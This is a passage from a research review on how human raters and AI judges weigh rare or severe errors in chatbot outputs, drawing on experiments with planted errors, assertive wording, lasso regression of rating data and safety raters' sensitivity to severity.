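Bad items can also affect how people judge the next item. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, reanalysed three earlier studies and ran two new experiments in which people saw positive and negative items one after another. Seeing a negative item first had more influence on ratings of a positive item than the reverse, even when people were supposed to judge the second item by itself. Earlier work by the same researchers found that the first item had less influence if people had to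 rate it before moving on. A rater who has just read a terrible answer may therefore rate the next one unfairly low, though perhaps less so if they scored the terrible one first.

These findings are not universal. Rozin and Royzman acknowledge a large literature on positive biases, and Burns and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to bad news when it is about themselves.

### Peaks, endings and extreme outcomes

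According to the peak-end rule, people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people endured the same minute followed by 30 seconds as the water warmed slightly. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain, because it ended less badly. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) lists the rule among several findings that portray people as oversensitive to rare events.

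The peak-end rule suggests that one appalling answer could dominate a user's memory of a long chat, especially if it came last, but only if the answer provoked a strong feeling. Users who believe an answer that gives the opposite of the correct verdict feel nothing unusual when they read it, so the worst answer in a chat may not affect their opinion of the chat.

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that extreme outcomes may carry so much weight because people evaluate an option by imagining a few of its outcomes, and extreme ones are more likely to come to mind. The model covers choices from experience as well as from description. A severe error could then have little influence on people because it is rare or a large influence because it is extreme, which may depend on whether they have ever encountered one.

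Drawing attention to a bad outcome doesn't necessarily give it more influence. In *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues had people sample coloured balls, and made a tone play and the ball flash whenever a rare one appeared. This gave a rare prize more weight in people's choices, but had no effect when the rare ball paid nothing. Winning nothing is a mild bad outcome, so the result may not hold for a real loss.

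### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of something influence judgements of its particular qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more closely than seemed plausible. Officers who thought well of a soldier tended to rate him highly on everything.

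In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating.

Good prose could have the same effect on a judgement of facts. A reader who likes how the Ellesby summary is written may not check who has to pay, or may notice the swap but deduct little for it because the rest seems competent. Halo effects can also work in the other direction, with a flaw in one respect lowering ratings of another. This may be why Hosking and colleagues' raters marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual.

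### Which experiments fit which judgement

Someone who forms an opinion of a chatbot over weeks of use is much like the students who clicked unmarked buttons. If the chatbot makes a severe error in 1% of its answers, about 86% of people who try 15 prompts will see none, and those who do see one may not recognise it. A developer who tries a model on a handful of prompts before deciding whether to adopt it has the same problem. Someone who reads in a safety report that 1% of answers are dangerously wrong is instead choosing from a description, and may well react more strongly than a regular user.

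A rater who scores one summary is judging a single output, not sampling a system. Negativity dominance is the more relevant finding if the summary contains an obvious blunder, and it predicts a harsh score. The halo effect predicts a generous score when the summary is fluent and the blunder is hard to see.

The raters behind leaderboards and reward models mostly judge single outputs or pairs, so they don't have to remember a system's earlier failures. The description-experience gap is therefore a poor explanation for why a leaderboard ranks an unreliable model too highly, though it may explain why that model's users don't complain.

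### From gambles to text

Wulff and colleagues compare monetary gambles to biologists' fruit flies because gambles are simple, convenient and have the same basic parts as many real decisions: options, consequences and probabilities. They also call the gamble "a somewhat odd creature" because it has no real content or context. Researchers have begun to look for similar gaps in medical decisions and consumer choice, which are closer to using a chatbot.

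The gambles differ from ratings in several ways that limit what we can infer from them. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and their rarest had a probability of 2.5%, while a severe AI error may occur once in a thousand answers. The stakes were also small: a loss of 32 points cost 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found no evidence that paying people according to their choices changed the size of the gap, but we can't infer from this what happens when the loss is a wrong dose of medicine. The players also bore their own losses, whereas a paid rater usually loses nothing when someone else acts on a bad answer.

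The most important difference is that players see the result of a gamble, whereas raters have to recognise an error themselves. A player who loses 32 points sees "−32" on the screen, but the Ellesby summary looks the same whether or not the names are in the right order. Even the experiments that removed sampling error therefore measure only how people weigh bad outcomes they have recognised.

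## Experiments that plant known errors in a text

Researchers measure how much an unrecognised error lowers ratings by planting one in a text and comparing the ratings of the versions with and without it. With the Ellesby summary, one group of raters would read that Northgate pays the town and another that the town pays Northgate. The rest of the text is the same, so any difference between the average scores is due to the swap.

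A researcher who plants an error knows where it is and how bad it is before the rating starts. When a system makes its own errors, someone has to find them all before anyone can say how many the raters missed. The effect of those errors on the rating is also harder to isolate. A model that swaps names may write worse sentences too, and either problem could lower its score.

When a planted error lowers the score only slightly, raters may have missed it or deducted little for it. The score alone doesn't show which, so the experiment needs another condition or measure. Showing raters the correct text makes the error hard to miss. Asking about accuracy separately keeps them from weighing it against other qualities, and giving them a task that depends on the text shows whether the error misled them.

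### True and false answers

In a 2023 experiment, Wu and Aji had GPT-4, then a leading model, write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions that need no special expertise. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some imitated an English learner who makes spelling or grammar mistakes. All of these came in versions of about 100 words and about 50 words. The researchers checked every answer by hand and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

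The example question asks how to deal with stress. The answer with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. The answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowd raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. The raters had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. These people needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no professional background in the subject of each question. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, served as automated judges.

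| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| One minor factual error, short | 1002 | 964 | 988 | 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several minor factual errors, short | 952 | 873 | 851 | 891 |
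| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Spelling mistakes, short | 941 | 986 | 824 | 841 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Grammatical mistakes, short | 921 | 855 | 582 | 662 |

The numbers are Elo ratings, so the gaps convert to win rates, counting a tie as half a win. The crowd's gap of 66 points between a correct answer and one with several major errors means the correct answer wins about 59% of the time. The experts' gap of 270 points means it wins about 83% of the time.

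Halving the length of a correct answer cost it 121 points with the crowd, nearly twice the cost of several major errors. A long answer full of bad advice would therefore beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. With the experts, the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time. (Some preference for length is reasonable here, because the criteria included the level of detail.)

The comparison in the table that best isolates severity is between answers with several minor errors and answers with several major ones. Both kinds of answer contain about three errors, so they differ mainly in how severe the errors are. The answers with major errors scored 132 points lower with the experts and 7 points lower with the crowd.

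The expert ratings are less precise than the crowd's. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, so the gap between two expert ratings has a standard error of very roughly 85 points. The 270-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 132-point gap could be. The crowd judged each kind about 880 times, which lowers the standard error to about 17 points. It rated answers with minor and major errors about the same, and a large real difference between them is unlikely.

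The experts made only one overall choice per pair, with the same instructions as the crowd, and still penalised severe errors heavily. They preferred ungrammatical but true answers to grammatical answers with major errors by 216 points. So a single overall choice doesn't force raters to underweight severe errors, and whether they do depends on who they are and how carefully they read.

### Missed or forgiven?

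The crowd may not have noticed the errors, or may have noticed them and not cared. Wu and Aji's second experiment helps show which, because raters judged each pair separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. A rater who had spotted the errors but preferred a longer or friendlier answer could favour that answer on helpfulness and still mark it down for accuracy.

When crowd raters scored accuracy alone, short correct answers got 963 and short answers with several major errors got 955, a difference too small to matter. This suggests that the main problem is raters failing to notice errors, sometimes because they don't make the effort to check, rather than deducting too little for them. Doubting the ten cups of coffee doesn't require medical training, and crowd raters who read the answers closely would probably have caught many of these errors.

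Asking about accuracy separately made a large difference for GPT-4. It rated long answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096) when judging overall quality. When Wu and Aji asked it only about accuracy, the order reversed, with 993 for the long answers and 1158 for the short ones. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors, but length outweighed them in its overall ratings. Its written explanations support this reading, since it sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one even after identifying errors in it. The judges date from 2023, so these results are little guide to how well current models check facts, but they show that an automated judge can find an error and still deduct too little for it.

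People can behave quite differently when asked to judge truth. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) gave each of 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained minor fabrications and six contained major ones. In one case, the minor version changed "white" to a pale violet hue, while the major version made it neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies. Participants could first like, dislike or share an answer, using buttons modelled on ChatGPT's. They then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

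| Answer | Mean accuracy rating | Judged correctly | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.99 | 72% | 71% | 10% |
| Minor fabrications | 3.21 | 29% | 52% | 28% |
| Major fabrications | 2.43 | 53% | 34% | 48% |

"Judged correctly" means a rating of 4 or 5 for a correct answer and 1 or 2 for a fabricated one. Random ratings would therefore catch 40% of the fabrications. People caught a smaller share of the minor fabrications than that, because they often believed them.

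The like button is the closest thing here to an overall rating, and likes did depend on how severe the errors were. Major fabrications halved the share of people who liked an answer, though a third still did. But nearly half had failed to rate those answers as inaccurate, so people who were fooled or unsure could account for all the likes. Accuracy ratings and likes were more closely related for fabricated answers than for correct ones, which suggests that people who noticed a fabrication tended not to like the answer. The averages don't show how many people noticed one and clicked "like" anyway.

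Half the participants saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning raised detection from 25% to 32% for minor fabrications and from 48% to 57% for major ones, without making people more suspicious of correct answers. Warned participants also disliked more of the fabricated answers. But the warning had no significant effect on likes, so a developer who counted only positive feedback would have missed the improvement.

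Nahar and colleagues defined major fabrications as substantial and noticeable, and minor ones as subtle. The major ones were therefore easier to spot by design, but not necessarily more harmful. Neon green, for example, is not obviously more harmful than pale violet. The Ellesby swap would count as minor under this definition because it is subtle, but as severe under almost any other.

### Errors that raters can hardly miss

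When raters are shown the right answer, the experiment depends much less on whether they notice the error. van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, did this with one-sentence descriptions of photographs. They wrote a correct Chinese description for each of seven photographs of a person in clothes of different colours. They then changed one character to make the gender, age, type of clothing or colour of clothing wrong. For example, a man in a yellow shirt on a tennis court became a woman, a boy, a man in a yellow coat or a man in a purple shirt.

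Sixty-one volunteers, most of them Taiwanese, rated all 28 faulty descriptions on a slider from 0 to 100, with the photograph and the correct description shown beside each one. Colour errors got the lowest scores of all. The researchers had expected them to be milder than errors about the type of garment, and had expected errors about the person to lower scores more than errors about the clothes.

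Sun, Chen and colleagues extended the experiment five years later in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025). In a laboratory, 25 students rated faulty descriptions of eight photographs. Each student compared the descriptions of four photographs with the photographs themselves and the descriptions of the other four with correct descriptions, then did the reverse. The researchers didn't tell the students that the descriptions they were rating contained errors.

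| Error | Mean score, van Miltenburg and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, with picture | Sun and colleagues, with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 41 | 25 | 26 |
| Clothing colour | 37 | 33 | 38 |
| Age | 51 | 53 | 51 |
| Clothing type | 46 | 53 | 59 |

(The last two columns come from the statistical model that Sun and colleagues fitted to their ratings.)

In both experiments, people lowered their ratings by different amounts for errors that were all exactly one character long. Gender and colour errors lowered ratings the most, although their order changed. van Miltenburg and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the gap they found between these two, so the studies conflict less than the table suggests. They conflict more over age and clothing type, but the 2020 difference between those could also have been due to chance. A master's thesis by Heracleous (2022),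 *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, repeated the experiment with English speakers and again found different scores for different types of error.

Neither of the Chinese experiments included correct descriptions for people to score, so the exact deduction for an error is unknown. But if a correct description would have scored close to 100, a single wrong character lowered the score by about 40 to 75 points. This fits the research on negativity dominance better than it fits the idea that people forgive errors in otherwise good text. The sentences were very short, though, with four or five facts each, so one wrong fact was a large part of the sentence.

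The deductions are harder to reconcile with severity in the sense of harm. Few readers would be harmed by believing that a tennis player's shirt was purple. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that colour errors got low scores because anyone can see them at a glance, and gender errors because gender matters socially. They add that the order would probably change with the purpose of the description, for example if a blind person were using it to find the right medicine. So even when everyone notices an error, the deduction may depend on how much the error stands out rather than how much harm it could do.

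The same researchers ask how their results should affect automated scoring. Weighting errors by the deductions people make would bring automated scores closer to human ones. But if those deductions are biased towards errors that are easy to notice, the automated scores would have the same bias.

Sun and colleagues gave the same descriptions to four language models, all from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave gender errors the lowest scores, as people did, but scored colour errors much less harshly than people did, at about the same level as age errors. The researchers attribute this to the way the human brain processes colour, a guess their experiment doesn't test. ByteDance's Doubao ranked the types of error in the same order as people did for text, but its scores for them were so similar that many of the differences could have been due to chance.

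The models' scores also depended heavily on whether the correct version was a text or a picture. GPT-4o scored the faulty descriptions about 30 points higher against a correct text than against the picture. The type of reference made little difference overall to people's scores, though the picture lowered them for colour and clothing errors. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human scores, with a correlation of 0.78 for text. A developer who used any of these models as a judge would have applied different penalties from the ones people apply, and neither set of penalties measures harm.

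### Readers who act on the text

A rating records a reader's opinion of an error, not whether the error misled anyone. Experimenters can test that by asking readers to use the text to complete a task. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, did this at a language museum in Washington. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read each of her four messages in Spanish with an English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

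The second and third translations contained errors, and the kind of error depended on the visitor's group. Some visitors saw clumsy English that left the right picture clear, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Others saw a change of meaning that didn't affect which picture fit. The remaining group saw a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. For example, one message said that the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a floor covered in writing. The translation read "Write letters and signs", which suggested a picture of a wall of handwritten notes.

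Of the 452 visitors in the analysis, the 36 with a high level of Spanish noticed every kind of error and chose just as well with them as without them. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the changes of meaning, even misleading ones. The 63 who knew none didn't reliably notice even the clumsy English. Misleading translations made both of these groups choose the wrong picture more often. No kind of error made visitors significantly less confident in their choices.

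This clearly separates how bad an error looks from how much damage it does. Most visitors couldn't see the error that did the damage. Knowing a few words of Spanish didn't help enough, nor did having the original message on the same screen.

At the end, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is an overall rating of a system, and visitors gave it after learning which of their choices had been wrong. Average willingness was 2.81 after clumsy but harmless errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. Misleading errors lowered willingness by about a tenth of a point compared with harmless changes of meaning, but awkward English lowered it at least as much. The experiment can't show whether visitors forgave the translator for misleading them, because someone who picked the wrong picture might have blamed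 their own reading or the pictures. Visitors also had almost nothing at stake.

PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors, which epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes as factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm the patient. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies. Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, although 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

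That last figure reflects a general opinion, much like an overall rating, from people who had just let several errors through. Expertise alone evidently doesn't ensure that people notice errors. Wu and Aji's experts compared two answers side by side and had only ten pairs to judge, while Biro and colleagues' doctors were working through a queue of messages with plausible replies already written. With 20 doctors and four errors, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a failure rate of around two-thirds is hard to attribute to chance.

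### Wrong names, negations and swapped roles

The false sentences in the Ellesby summary and the vaping advice use only words that fit the subject, but two names have been swapped or a "not" has been added or removed. Researchers have planted many errors like these, mostly to test automated metrics rather than people. *GO FIGURE* (2020) negated verbs in summaries and replaced names with others from the same source, and *BUMP* (2022) had people edit specified errors into summaries of news articles.

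Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, collected human scores for altered texts. They wrote 34 rules for adding an error to a sentence, such as a negation, a wrong number or a wrong name. One changed "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". For each rule, they subtracted the drop in an automated metric's score from the drop in the human score. This method assumes that the human deduction is correct, so it doesn't test whether people deduct enough.

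The wrong director is also easier to catch than the Ellesby swap. A reader who knows the film will notice "Kate", but nothing in the Ellesby summary hints at the error. Of the experiments above, Xiao and colleagues' misleading translations are the most similar to the swap, since the English made sense and most visitors couldn't check it against the Spanish. If raters resemble those visitors, they will usually miss a swapped role unless they check the source, and many won't do that unprompted.

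Raters who check a text against its source can also mark correct passages as errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers compared short summaries with longer descriptions and marked the errors. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as false. An experiment with only faulty texts would have counted such workers as vigilant, so a good design also includes clean texts and counts the false alarms.

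### Errors in every second text

Each text in these experiments contains few planted errors, but a large share of the texts contain at least one. Half of Wu and Aji's kinds of answer contained factual errors, and a sixth contained major ones. Two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were partly invented, as were half of the translations at the museum. Van Miltenburg and colleagues and Sun and colleagues asked people to rate only descriptions that were wrong. The doctors' simulation had the lowest rate, with errors in four of 18 drafts (22%). Researchers plant errors this often because participants would otherwise have to read far more texts. At a rate of 1%, each of Nahar and colleagues' 419 participants would have needed to read 100 answers, on average, to encounter one error.

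None of these designs therefore tests how people treat a system that is nearly always right. The high error rates may make raters more vigilant than they would be in ordinary use, because someone who has just read several false answers has a reason to doubt the next one. The effect of the warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggests that suspicion improves detection. A reader who has seen 99 good summaries may have stopped checking before reaching the Ellesby one.

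The experts' ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment can be used to estimate how a rare severe error would affect a ranking. A system that always wrote long correct answers would beat one that always wrote short correct answers about 68.3% of the time. If 1% of the long answers contained several major errors, the rate would fall to about 67.9%. Nearly half of the long answers would have to contain such errors before the two systems ranked equally.

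## Chatbot answers rated overall and checked for errors

To study errors at their natural rate, researchers can take answers as models wrote them, have people rate them overall, and separately check the same answers for errors. They can then measure how much lower the flawed answers score. The weakness of this approach is that checkers miss many errors.

### Ten types of error in 900 outputs

Hosking and colleagues used this approach in 2023 with 900 outputs, 180 from each of four language models and 180 written by people. The tasks were summarising a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. One group of crowd raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5. Another group marked each of ten possible errors as present or absent. The Ellesby swap would count as an "inconsistency", meaning the output misrepresents what was in the request.

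When the researchers regressed overall scores on these marks, refusals lowered the scores far more than factual errors or inconsistencies did, and four of the ten types had no weight.

Refusals are also the easiest error to see. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check. *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which searches preference datasets for the features that drive people's choices, found that visitors to the Arena website also tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

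Overall scores and error marks can rank models differently, as they did for Falcon 40B and MPT 30B. Raters found inconsistencies in 8.1% of Falcon's outputs and 3.1% of MPT's, irrelevant material in 6.9% and 2.2%, and refusals in 2.8% and 0.3%, though MPT had slightly more factual errors, at 5.6% to Falcon's 4.2%. Yet raters who gave only an overall score put Falcon marginally ahead, by 3.79 to 3.76. Raters who gave an overall score after working through the error list preferred MPT, by 3.77 to 3.66. Differences this small in the overall scores could be due to chance, so the reversal is only suggestive.

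### How the regression can hide a rare error

Harmful content was among the types that got no weight. So few outputs contained any that the method may have made this result inevitable.

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that predict the overall scores most accurately. Hosking and colleagues used lasso, a variant that adds a penalty proportional to the size of each weight. A type of error gets a weight only if including it improves the predictions by more than the penalty. This is a sensible way to discard predictors that don't matter, but including a rare error can improve the predictions only for the few outputs that contain it, however much it affects their scores.

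scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, the documentation for a widely used version of the method, gives the quantity that lasso minimises. In words, it is:

(1 / 2n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + α × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

Here n is the number of outputs and α sets the charge, which was 0.01 in this study. Suppose an error occurs in a share p of the outputs, independently of other errors, and lowers their scores by d points on average. The first small unit of weight then improves the prediction term at a rate of p(1 − p)d, while the charge rises at a rate of α. The best weight is the one at which a further increase would gain exactly what it costs:

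weight = d − α / (p(1 − p))

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. When p is 1% and α is 0.01, the amount subtracted is 1.01. An error found in 1% of outputs therefore gets a weight above zero only if it lowers the rating by more than 1.01 points, and one that lowers it by 2.5 points gets a weight of about 1.5.

The table applies this formula to the ten types of error, averaging the rates that Hosking and colleagues report for the five sources of text.

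| Type of error | Share of outputs | Smallest deduction that would register |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or offensive content | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| Acting beyond a chatbot's limits | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| Self-contradiction | 1.6% | 0.7 |
| Refusing a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Wrong format or length | 2.6% | 0.4 |
| Repetition | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant material | 5.2% | 0.2 |
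| Inconsistency with the request | 5.7% | 0.2 |
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.2 |

The average output scored 3.65, so harmful outputs would score only about 2.65 points below average even if every rater gave them a 1. That is less than the 3.6 points needed, so by this calculation the regression would have given harmful content no weight however strongly the raters objected to it.

The calculation assumes that the researchers used the standard formula and coded each error as 0 or 1. Their paper doesn't name the software or mention any rescaling. If they had first divided each error's marks by their standard deviation, which is a common step, an error found in 1% of answers would have needed to lower the overall score by only about a tenth of a point to avoid being hidden by the penalty. The paper describes each weight as the expected drop in the overall score when the error is present, which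 fits unscaled marks better. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo have published the ratings and their analysis notebooks in *human-feedback-paper*, so anyone can settle the question by fitting the model again without a penalty. The researchers also reran the regression leaving out one type of error at a time, and the weights barely changed, but that test can't reveal errors hidden by the penalty if the penalty stays the same.

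The penalty probably made the gap between the weights for refusals and factual errors look smaller than it was. Under the same assumptions, it took about 0.5 points off the weight for refusals and only 0.2 off the weight for factual errors. It therefore does not explain why factual errors lowered ratings less than refusals did. A better explanation is that raters often missed factual errors.

### Assertive wording

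In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how confident the answers sounded. They collected 1,500 outputs from five models, using hidden instructions to set the style. They told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. They also collected some outputs without a style instruction. Separate groups again scored the outputs and marked their errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

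| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

(These figures leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% when the model had to sound cautious.)

The crowd found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. For every ten factual errors that the researchers' rates imply, the crowd marked about six in cautious answers, two in ordinary ones and one in assertive ones. Cautious answers contained fewer errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd was also more willing to find errors in them.

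The researchers checked 300 outputs for each type of error, or about 60 per style, so their percentages have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Even with that margin, the results show that the crowd missed most factual errors in ordinary and assertive answers, but they don't establish that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones.

The crowd raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. That leaves little time to look anything up, so raters may have relied on a confident tone instead of checking.

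More assertive outputs also got higher overall scores. The correlation between perceived assertiveness and overall score was 0.68, and outputs written under the cautious instruction got the worst ratings. Raters may have liked assertive answers, or, as the researchers point out, good answers may sound more assertive. Either way, the answers in which the crowd missed the most errors also tended to score well.

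A label saying that a chatbot is confident can have a similar effect to a confident tone. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. Among people who also saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. Ratings for correct and incorrect answers also averaged almost exactly 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so showing high rather than low confidence raised ratings about as much as the answer being correct.

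People also miss errors in answers to their own questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations in which users had chosen between answers. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, tested the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the correct answers propaganda. That user may have preferred a false answer because they believed it, rather than because they missed an error.

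### Finding the few bad summaries

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well crowd raters and automated judges could find the bad outputs a developer needs to know about to fix a system. They used existing machine-written summaries of news articles, which people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They treated the ratings of three developers of summarisation systems as correct and called a summary unacceptable on a given quality if the developers rated it 3 or lower.

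Precision is the share of summaries flagged as bad that are actually bad, and recall is the share of bad summaries that a rater flags.

| Quality | Unacceptable summaries | Crowd precision | Crowd recall | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 46% | 22% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency | 9.6% | 8% | 17% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 9% | 30% | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 24% | 17% | 44% | 69% |

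A swapped name would make a summary inconsistent with its article. Of 1,000 summaries, about 96 would be inconsistent. Crowd raters would find about 16 of them and wrongly flag nearly 190 others. GPT-4 would find 68 and wrongly flag about 37.

Flagging summaries at random would give a precision equal to the share of bad summaries, which is 9.6% for consistency. The crowd did slightly worse than that on consistency, and only slightly better than random on the other three qualities. The raters judged consistency separately, so they didn't have to weigh it against good writing. They therefore failed to notice the errors, rather than noticing them and deducting too little. But this group of raters was unusually weak, and Li and colleagues describe it as low-quality crowdsourcing. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study at least recognised an answer to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the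 time.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. A judge who accepted every summary would be right about consistency 90.4% of the time without finding any of the bad ones. Li and colleagues therefore compared judges by their F1 score for bad summaries, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

Combining judges helped only when the judges were good. Averaging the scores of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B gave an F1 of 0.72 for inconsistent summaries, compared with 0.69 for the best of the three alone. A panel of three weaker models scored 0.29, no better than its best member. Averaging the crowd's ratings gave 0.15, slightly below the 0.16 of the best individual rater. These results fit how majority votes work, since adding raters doesn't help catch an error that most of them miss.

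The judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and most newer models would probably do better. The summaries are even older, and some consist of sentences copied from the article. The developers' ratings are also imperfect, since Li and colleagues found a case where a panel spotted fluency errors the developers had overlooked.

Li and colleagues conclude that overall ratings are likely to work better than ratings of fixed qualities, because automated judges don't keep the qualities separate. For example, some judges marked a summary down for coherence because it contained a false statement. This is a reasonable argument for using overall ratings to flag bad outputs, but a developer couldn't tell from a low overall score whether a summary reversed a verdict or lacked capital letters. GPT-4 balanced precision and recall best on consistency, which suggests that a narrow question about facts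 can work well.

### Whether a higher score means more harm

Even raters who notice a problem may not give it a score that reflects how bad it is. Someone might give 3 out of 4 for harm to everything they dislike, or use only 0 and 4. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) call the ability to reflect differences in harm "responsiveness to severity" and divide it into two abilities. Raters can order severity if the outputs they give higher harm scores are more likely to be serious violations. They can discriminate if they give violations higher harm scores than acceptable outputs.

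Severity can't be observed directly, so the researchers needed something to compare the scores with. They used data from *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 630 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity rated about 1,000 AI-generated images, together with the prompts that produced them, for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. About five trained raters also judged each image as safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

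Mishra and colleagues measure ordering by sorting images by the score a group gave them, then calculating how often the trained raters called the images at each score unsafe. Suppose the shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 30%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The step from 1 to 2 adds nothing to the measure because images with either score were called unsafe equally often. If the share fell at a higher score, the measure would go down. They measure discrimination by estimating roughly how often a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

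East Asian and Latinx raters discriminated between safe and unsafe images about as well as other groups but scored lowest on ordering. As the East Asian group's scores rose from 1 to 3, the trained raters did not become consistently more likely to call the image unsafe. Averaging these scores would treat a 3 as two points more harmful than a 1. Standard rank correlations mostly did not reflect the weaker ordering, because they closely tracked discrimination rather than ordering.

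When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of the trained raters, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both abilities, which had not been true before. The researchers suggest this happened because a crowd's collective judgement may not reflect harm as historically marginalised groups perceive it. They warn against using the measures to exclude groups, since a low score may mean that raters see a harm the standard leaves out. On a separate set of more than 100,000 comments rated for toxicity, raters aged 18 to 24 were the most responsive to severity as the crowd saw it, perhaps because the comments came from websites that young people use.

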